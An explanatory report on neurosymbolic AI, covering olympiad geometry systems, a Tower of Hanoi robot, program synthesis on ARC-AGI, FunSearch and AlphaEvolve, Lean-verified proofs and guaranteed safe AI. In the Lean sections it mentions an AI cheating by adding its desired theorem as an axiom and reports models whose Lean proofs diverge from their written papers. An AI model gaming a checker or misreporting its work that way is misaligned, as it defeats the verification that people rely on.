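The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, tackles its geometry problems with a symbolic engine and a small language model. The engine applies rules, such as "two triangles with matching sides have matching angles", until it can deduce nothing new. If it hasn't proved the required statement, the language model adds a point or line to the diagram and the engine tries again.

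To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the language model can suggest the midpoint of the third side. The line to that midpoint splits the triangle in two, and the engine can show that the halves are congruent. The engine also produced the language model's 100 million training examples by deducing facts from random diagrams.

AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, solved 25 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, while GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved none. The engine alone solved 14. DeepMind gave 10 as the best earlier result, but Shiven Sinha and colleagues soon solved 21 without any neural network by combining the engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s. AlphaGeometry's language model therefore added less than the original comparison suggested.

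At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used an improved AlphaGeometry for the geometry problem and AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a proof checker can verify, for the other problems. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI entered language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit. ByteDance also entered Seed-Prover, which combines a language model with a proof checker and a geometry engine.

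| Year | System | Symbolic part | Points out of 42 | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Proof checker and geometry engine | 28 | Two mathematicians, using IMO rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google) | None | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | None | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | Proof checker and geometry engine | 30 | IMO coordinators |

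A score of 35 earned a gold medal in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable because the problems were different, but Seed-Prover faced the same problems as the two language models and scored five points less, though it solved one more problem after the contest. The language models solved the geometry problem without a geometry engine. The IMO's president said the organisers could confirm that proofs were correct but not how a company had produced them or how much compute it used.

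The symbolic engine's lead in geometry therefore lasted about a year and a half. It still has the advantage that a program can check every step of its proofs, while experts had to mark the proofs written in English by hand.

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known recent example of a neurosymbolic system outperforming an end-to-end neural network comes from Tufts University. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi. The arm must move a stack of blocks from the left platform to the right one, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. Moving three blocks takes at least 7 moves, and moving four takes at least 15.

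The end-to-end competitor was π₀, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Duggan and colleagues trained one version on the single instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". They gave a second version an optimal plan, one step at a time. Their system detects the blocks, works out a plan with a conventional planning program, and carries out each step with a small neural network.

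| | VLA | VLA given the plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three blocks | 34.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

The neurosymbolic system used about 1% of the training energy, and this doesn't count the energy that went into π₀ before Duggan and colleagues adapted it. When solving the three-block puzzle, it used 10% to 12% as much energy as the VLAs. (The news site SciTechDaily gives 5%, which doesn't match the paper's own measurements.)

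Duggan and colleagues say that nobody wrote the puzzle's rules into the system, but its 50 demonstrations came with information that the VLAs didn't get. Duggan and colleagues adapted a method from *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In that method, a person labels each demonstrated move and compares snapshots to mark which situations are the same. This produces a map of situations and the moves between them. A solver then finds the simplest set of rules that would produce exactly this map.

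Lorang and colleagues assume that the map is complete and contains no errors. The three-block puzzle has 27 legal arrangements, connected by 39 reversible moves. A complete map of them shows that larger blocks can't go on smaller ones, because no such move appears. The planner therefore received labelled data that could reveal the rules, though not the rules as text. The user also specifies the start and goal in a form the planner can read. The VLA, by contrast, had to infer the rules and the goal from 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games.

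The VLA that received an optimal plan never solved the puzzle, so a lack of planning can't fully explain the gap. Much of it comes from clumsy movement. If each move succeeds 87% of the time and failures are independent, seven moves in a row succeed 0.87⁷ = 38% of the time, close to the VLA's actual 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the neurosymbolic system, which achieved 95%. With four blocks, it gives the VLA a 12% chance, but the VLA never succeeded, apparently because it repeated the movements for three blocks instead of following a plan for four.

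The baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Duggan and colleagues left on a default training setting meant for a different data format, though they report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern. They also tested only one VLA. GPT-5 found the optimal plan in 84% of cases when given pictures of the start and goal along with the rules, so a language model could do much of the planner's job.

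Results from other robots also favor neurosymbolic systems. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports that after the first step of long simulated tasks, a VLA with an explicit list of steps completed 57.9% of them, compared with 40.9% for a general-purpose VLA. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) complicates the comparison because its robot also planned, but learned the description of the world that Lorang and colleagues had needed a person to supply. The robot completed a real four-disk Tower of Hanoi by planning with a model learned from its own undirected play.

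### Who can claim the successes?

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts many of the field's best-known systems as neurosymbolic, including AlphaGeometry, the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Leaked source code showed that Claude Code has a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, which he compares to classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, which means training larger models with more data and compute.

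Supporters of scaling, by contrast, see Claude Code as evidence for Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more compute eventually beat built-in human knowledge. Programmers have had compilers and if-then rules for decades, but these became a useful programming assistant only once large language models could write good code. Szeider (2026) also notes in his course *Neurosymbolic AI* that in tool calling the model itself decides whether and when to use a tool. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) add in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* that methods which train networks together with symbolic reasoning have had trouble scaling beyond simple problems.

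The label "neurosymbolic" is defensible, since the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which lists Kautz's papers, describes the field as giving language models formal reasoning tools. But that definition covers almost any chatbot with a calculator, so the label does little to explain why a system works.

Marcus's claim about the cause needs separate evidence. The leaked file shows that Claude Code contains a lot of ordinary code, but not how much that code improves the results. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without the code, and the same code with stronger and weaker models. In the Go ratings and the NePTune comparison, the same model was tested with and without its symbolic part, and the symbolic part helped in both.

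AlphaFold is a weaker example for Marcus's argument. Its 2021 version searches databases for related proteins and has geometric constraints built into its network, but the network predicts the protein's shape. In 2024 its developers replaced the specialised geometric part with a more general one and reported better accuracy on many kinds of molecules.

Marcus is more cautious about the Tufts robot. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he writes that the system is purpose-built and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea".

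### Where the symbolic part still helps

A symbolic component doesn't gain a lasting advantage just because a task has exact rules. CLEVR has exact rules too, but its questions come from 90 templates, and a network with enough training examples learned to answer them almost perfectly. The Tufts robot had few demonstrations and had to solve a longer puzzle than any it had been shown, which makes a planner that can apply the same rules to a new arrangement much more useful.

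Chess is different because more data hasn't removed the need for search. Games reach positions that no one has seen before, and the rules determine exactly what each move does, so a program can keep improving its choice by looking further ahead. A robot's planner can't predict the results of its actions as exactly, since a block may slip.

The advantage shrinks when someone has to list the objects and actions in advance. A warehouse that stacks numbered crates under fixed loading rules could use a planner like the one from Tufts, and a safety inspector could read its plan before the robot arm moved. A robot that tidies kitchens would encounter objects that weren't on the list, and the planner couldn't include them in its plan. In both places, the inspector would still have to trust a neural network to recognise the objects.

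## Can program synthesis deliver general reasoning that people can read?

A computer program can express any calculation, whereas a decision tree or a points score can express only certain kinds of rule. For example, a program can compute the parity function, which small trees cannot represent. People can also read a program if it is short. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that does a given task. The user describes the task, usually with a few examples of inputs and outputs, and the computer looks for code that reproduces them.

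### The search problem

Suppose a small language has 50 operations, such as "sort the list" and "double every number", and a program applies them one after another. The number of possible programs is 50 raised to the power of the program's length:

| Operations in the program | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 6,250,000 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 |

A computer that tests a million programs a second needs about five minutes to try every program of length five and about 3,100 years to try every program of length ten.

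A program can also fit the examples and still be wrong. If the only example turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], both "sort the list" and "move the first item to the end" fit. A second example that turns [5, 9, 4] into [4, 5, 9] rules out "move the first item to the end".

A neural network can shorten the search by using the examples to rank the operations. If it narrows the choice to five operations at each step, only 5⁵ = 3,125 programs of length five remain. A bad ranking can slow the search or make it fail, but it doesn't corrupt the result, because the computer still runs every candidate on the examples.

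### A system that builds its own language

The other way to shorten the search is to make the programs shorter. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) does both by repeating three steps. First, it uses a neural network to guide its search for programs that solve a set of training tasks. Then it rewrites the solutions to expose code they have in common, and adds the most useful shared pieces to its library as new operations. Finally, it trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on random tasks it generates from the library.

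The number of programs a search must try is roughly the number of likely operations at each step, raised to the power of the program's length. Adding operations to the library increases the choices at each step but shortens the program. With 50 operations, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁴ programs of length 32. If adding 20 more operations shortens the program to five steps, there are only 1.7 billion programs of that length.

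These lengths come from DreamCoder's program for sorting a list. DreamCoder first learned an operation that filters a list, used it to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list with five function calls, which amount to "get the nth largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on". It found this program in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for that version would take more than 10⁷² years.

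DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", before learning and 79.6% after training on only 128 tasks, with ten minutes for each problem. With the hour and eight processors that a 2017 competition had allowed, it solved 84.3%, against 82.4% for the best competitor. But the fields it was tested on are narrow, and it had to learn a separate library for each one.

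### Coloured grids

The main test of whether program synthesis works more generally is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows typically three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule, such as "keep only the largest shape and flip it", turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and every task has a different rule. Two people who tried the original hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%.

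Program synthesis did better than deep learning at first. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner of the 2020 ARC contest scored 20% by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations, while no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. The language model GPT-3 scored zero. By the end of 2023, the best score had risen only to 33%.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used the language model GPT-4o to write thousands of Python programs for each task. His system ran them on the example grids, had the model repair the most promising ones, and used those that fitted the examples. It scored 43% on a set of hidden tasks, while GPT-4o scored 5% when answering directly. But the best search over hand-written operations had reached 40% on a similar set, and Chollet and colleagues saw no decisive advantage for the language model at comparable compute. They estimated that Greenblatt's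 method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%.

The highest scores in the contest that year came from neural networks that store the rules they learn in their weights, where nobody can read them. The leading teams, including MindsAI (55.5%) and the ARChitects (53.5%), used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples of each new task. The network then predicts the answer directly.

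### Programs and direct prediction solve different tasks

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches more carefully. The researchers trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same artificial tasks, which a language model had generated from 100 hand-written programs. One copy learned to write a Python program for each task, and the other learned to predict the output grid.

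On 400 test tasks, the program writer solved 18.78% and the direct predictor 15.25%. A combination that used direct prediction only when no program fitted the examples solved 26.50%. The two therefore had at most about 30 solved tasks in common, out of roughly 75 for the program writer and 61 for the predictor.

Li and colleagues retrained their models from different random starting points to check whether the program-writing and direct-prediction models had solved different tasks by chance. Models of the same kind kept solving the same tasks. Programs did better on exact calculations and rules with several steps, while direct prediction, which is opaque, did better on vaguer visual patterns. This is evidence against relying only on readable programs, at least with models of that size.

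About 9% of the programs that fitted all of a task's examples still gave the wrong answer on the new grid. A majority vote among the fitting programs would have corrected about half of these errors.

### How much of the later progress came from programs?

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder tasks of the same kind. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem in text before answering, scored 3.0% in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Results*, the official table of scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 had 95.8% by November.

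Explicit programs can account for only a small part of this rise. Here are the main steps, with the late-2025 figures from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Where the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| o3, May 2025 | 3.0% | Hidden reasoning text |
| NVARC, contest winner, November 2025 | 24.0% | Network weights |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 31% | Hidden reasoning text |
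| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | Candidate solutions improved in rounds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 92.5% | Hidden reasoning text |

The company Poetiq wrapped Google's model in a loop that tests and improves its solutions, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes as iterative program transformation. The loop added 23 points but raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The researchers Eric Pang and Jeremy Berman evolved explicit solutions in Python and in plain English. Later models passed Poetiq's score without any outside search for programs, so there is no public evidence that explicit programs produced the rest of the rise in scores.

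Program synthesis may have contributed to some companies' AI results without outsiders seeing it, because a model could write and run code before returning an answer. Chollet and colleagues predicted in 2024 that every leading AI system would adopt program synthesis within two years.

Training on similar tasks may also explain some of the rise. Developers can generate millions of ARC-like puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train models on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) suggests that this happened, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the testers' prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

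Chollet and colleagues argue that the reasoning text is itself a program in natural language, which would mean that program synthesis has succeeded. But a Python program does the same thing on any computer, whereas only the model can carry out its own reasoning text. Lipton's point that an account can differ from the process behind it also applies here. The text can also be very long. On one task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while a version that thinks for longer used 138,000, about the length of a novel.

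### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 25%. The testers stop a model after about five times the human number of actions, so a level finished just before that limit scores about 4%. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, partly because of this harsh formula.

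OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in September 2026, but its score depended on what it kept from earlier turns, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, which people can read. In a second set-up, the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and software condenses long histories. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Its best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%, at a lower effort.

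Limiting the model to readable notes therefore lowered its score by 36 points, though some of the difference may come from the condensing rather than the hidden reasoning. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Chollet considers such settings fair because they are general-purpose and available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

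Astra's notes are at least partly readable. It invented a shorthand for planned changes to the coloured parts of a game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A person can decode this with the game on the screen, but would struggle without it.

When testers let Astra run code, it wrote ordinary programs too. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. An inspector could read and test these programs. They are the closest that the ARC tests have come to general reasoning in readable form, but the model chose when to write them, and its reasons are in its weights rather than in the programs.

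### Readable programs from an opaque proposer

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve produce programs as their final output. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to alter some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program, and the best ones go back into the population. FunSearch, the older system, used much the same loop to evolve a single function inside a larger program.

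FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. Here, a cap set is a collection of points with eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points are on a line. Three different points are on a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of three. The largest previously known cap set had 496 of the 3⁸ = 6,561 possible points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

The language model wrote a short function that gives each point a priority, rather than listing the points itself. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. Anyone can check the result separately. Two points determine exactly one third point on their line, so a computer can work out that point for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirm that it is not in the set. This proves that the cap set is valid, but not that no larger one exists.

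Reading the code also helped the mathematicians. On a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in a function that FunSearch had found, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result than before. A bare list of points would have made the symmetry much harder to spot.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source counterpart, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's secret system.

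### What people can still check

A program proposed by an opaque language model avoids Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations, that they can differ from the model they explain, because the program itself computes the answers. The user can run it on new inputs, change a line, or discard the language model. If the evaluator checks everything that matters, as with cap sets, it doesn't matter why the model proposed the program.

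Most tasks have no such evaluator. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. A scheduler that does well on the evaluator's sample of jobs might still fail on an unusual day, unless someone proves that it can't. The hard part becomes specifying exactly what the program should do, rather than writing it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

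The user also learns nothing about the next program the proposer will write. That is fine for a single mathematical construction, but an assistant that writes new code for every request would need someone to check each program.

### When programs get long

Length can make a program unreadable even if every line is clear. Ellis and colleagues describe the 32-call version of their sorting program as "long and cryptic", although it does the same thing as the five-call version. A person may be able to follow a single run of a long program without understanding the whole program, as with a deep decision tree.

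Splitting a program into named parts, as DreamCoder's library does, makes it easier to understand only if the names are accurate. A language model writes names and comments along with the code, but neither affects what the program does. If a function called "remove_duplicates" also drops blank entries, its name misleads the reader even though the code is readable.

Developers can also search for shorter programs. AlphaEvolve already uses program length and complexity to keep its population varied, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A user could also penalize length in the score, much as GOSDT penalizes each leaf of a tree, but this would probably lose some performance on harder problems.

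There is little evidence that short generated programs are easy to understand. Ellis and colleagues, who are experts in the field, judged the readability of DreamCoder's code themselves. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's numbers were sometimes worse at catching its mistakes. A fair test would therefore ask programmers who had never seen the generated code to find the errors in it.

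## What is gained when a neural network proposes and a formal checker certifies?

If nobody can tell whether a generated program has errors, a user can ask for a proof that it has none. FunSearch's cap set didn't need a proof of this kind, because a computer could test every pair of points. But many useful claims cover infinitely many cases, such as every input a program might receive, and only a proof can show that those claims are true.

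Language models often write convincing proofs that contain mistakes. A proof checker removes the need to trust the model. The neural network proposes a proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. The network's size and opacity don't matter, because the checker examines only its output. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, by contrast, prove properties of the network itself and don't scale well to large ones.

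### A theorem in Lean

Most of the recent systems write their proofs in a language called Lean. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if two whole numbers, a and b, are each twice a whole number, then a + b is also twice a whole number. The last three lines are the proof. They name the two halves k and m, give k + m as half of the sum, and call a built-in procedure, omega, to do the arithmetic.

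Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that the argument works for every a and b. If the proof had used k × m instead, Lean would have rejected it. With a = 6 and b = 10, for example, k × m is 15, and twice that is 30, while a + b is 16.

The omega procedure is complicated and could contain bugs. But it has to produce a complete proof for the kernel to check, so a bug in omega can't get a false theorem accepted. The same is true of errors made by a neural network that proposes proofs.

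### What people still have to check

Lean's kernel could have a bug, but it has only a few thousand lines of code, and people have written independent versions to check it against. A proof also rests on axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. An AI system could cheat by adding the theorem it wants as a new axiom. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on the equations of fluid flow, uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

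In *Updates*, the developer gasstationmanager (2026) warns that newcomers may trust an AI-written proof just because it compiles. The remedy is to keep the theorem statements in a separate folder and use two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the proofs against them. Lean's public leaderboard for hard problems also uses Comparator.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, but checking only the statement can save a lot of work. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in 249 pages. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a reader has to check only twelve formal statements to know what Lean confirmed.

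Reading the theorem's statement can also correct a headline. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question that asks whether smoothly flowing fluids can develop infinite speeds. *The Positive Defect Problem* points out that the theorem covers fluids with an outside force acting on them. The prize rules allow that version, but the question without such a force is still open.

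### How AlphaProof learns from the checker

A checker can also train the network, because it can mark millions of attempts without human help. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way.

At each point in a proof, the network takes the remaining goals as input, suggests next steps like the "obtain" lines above, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the most promising suggestions in Lean, which rejects invalid steps and returns the new goals after valid ones. The network then trains on each completed proof, which makes it more likely to suggest similar steps on the next problem.

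The network needs many problems to practise on, and few existed in Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean, which gave AlphaProof about 80 million formal problems. A mistranslation does little harm because the result is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants, such as special cases, and trains on them together with the original. If the task is to prove a statement for every whole number, one variant might be to prove it for even numbers only.

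At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, one of which only five students solved. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. It needed several days of computation, while the students had nine hours, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). People also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

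Checking with Lean eliminates hallucinations in proofs, but it doesn't verify that a translated problem matches the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* therefore goes too far in claiming that checking with Lean completely eliminates hallucinations. DeepMind had people translate the contest problems because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem.

### Provers after AlphaProof

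Formal provers improved quickly. The Putnam competition for North American university students has twelve problems, and the typical contestant solves at most one. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven of the 2025 problems in Lean, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems, on which the first Seed-Prover had trailed the best language models.

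Contest problems no longer separate the best systems, so researchers have moved to unsolved ones. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,615 statements in Lean, of which 1,029 are open research conjectures. Unlike an ordinary test, these conjectures need no answer key, because a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody knew before. The statements must still be formalized correctly, since an error could make a famous conjecture easy to prove.

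Formal proofs of research mathematics also take less human labour than they used to. One mathematician guided an AI system to a formal proof of a result in mathematical physics in ten days, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with Lean proofs, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share of main results with a formal proof at about 42%. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and 216 didn't.

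OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean, a formal checker, would have rejected that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

Even a low rate of false confidence can make many of a model's unchecked solutions wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can solve 300 of 4,000 open problems and wrongly believes it has solved 2% of the other 3,700. It would report 374 solutions, of which 74, or about one in five, would be wrong. The share is this high because most of the problems are too hard for the model. Requiring a Lean proof of the correct statement would remove all 74.

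Experts can't easily replace the formal checker. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven notable and only one with a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the ones without Lean proofs.

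Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. He would have learned from a Lean proof that the result was true, but probably not why. A formal proof can be fully verifiable and still be as hard to interpret as a neural network.

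### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

When a result has a Lean proof, the checker certifies that proof but not the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked ChatGPT to write in Lean a wrong proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the wrong factors give −1 and the correct ones give 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might have believed the wrong one.

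They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five. In another, the two use different arguments and reach different bounds. Such mismatches are expected because the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the final theorem, and it isn't rewarded for keeping to the original argument.

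Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the theorem is false. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The risk is mainly for mathematicians who reuse an intermediate step from the paper, since Lean may have checked a different step.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in the worst case, harder than any problem a computer can solve. In practice, ChatGPT found each of the two mismatches in about three minutes when asked to look for them, and the researchers then checked them by hand.

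### Programs that come with proofs

The same division of labour works for software. A person writes a specification, the network writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and the checker accepts or rejects the pair.

People did this by hand long before language models could. The best-known case is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including time spent building tools, or about half a working day per line of code.

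Testing found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then found another 144. But few organisations can spend ten times as much on proving a program as on writing it, so most software has no proof.

Language models could change that. In 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues published Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model they tried wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks and a correct specification for 51%, but proved its code correct for only 3.6% on the first attempt. Harmonic later reported that its Aristotle system could complete 96.8% of the proofs.

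A larger benchmark from September 2025, by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, has 12,504 specifications in three languages. The model has to write the program and the proof:

| Language | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Dafny and Verus call automatic solvers that fill in many routine steps, while Lean needs more explicit proofs. The tasks also differ between languages, so the table doesn't rank the languages fairly. These scores are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot at Lean since then.

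The benchmarks contain short programs, mostly like those in programming exercises. A kernel is harder to verify because its parts depend on each other, so one proof has to rely on facts about the whole system. John Cook, a mathematical consultant, argues in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) that useful targets lie in between, such as proving that a set of security policies is consistent or that a smart contract, a program that moves money automatically, can't lose more than a fixed amount. He considers these easier than research mathematics, and their value is easier to measure.

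### What the specification leaves out

A proof guarantees only what the specification requires. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, a proof that the program meets the specification wouldn't show that it runs fast enough to be useful.

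A theorem can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other. If it begins "for every number below 5 and above 7", any conclusion is provable, because no such number exists. Such a contradiction is easy to miss in a long specification with dozens of assumptions. The 51% score for specifications on Verina suggests that language models can't be left to write them unsupervised either, though newer models probably do better.

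Studies of verified software find that the remaining faults mostly come from assumptions about things outside the verified code, such as how the operating system or the network behaves. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, all caused by such assumptions.

Klein's proof of the seL4 kernel similarly assumed that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read protected memory. A proof about a kernel's C code can't rule out an attack like that.

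### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this method from theorems and programs to the actions of advanced AI. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* that this is the only way to control AI that is more capable than people. They proposed that AI systems turn what they have learned into ordinary programs with proofs attached, and that chips run only programs with valid proofs. Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, so people could safely use a proof from an AI they don't trust.

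David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others developed the idea further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme now funds work on it. In the paper's framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

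Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres a second and can brake to a stop in one second, which takes 1 metre. The world model assumes that people walk at up to 1.5 metres a second, and the specification is that the robot never hits anyone while moving. The robot must therefore start braking by the time a person is 2.5 metres away, because the two could cover that distance together before it stops. A neural network can propose any route, and the verifier rejects any plan that breaks the 2.5-metre rule.

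The guarantee fails if somebody runs. The engineers could assume that people move at up to 6 metres a second, but then the robot would have to brake at 7 metres and would hardly move in a busy aisle. The guarantee also fails if the robot's camera doesn't detect the person.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

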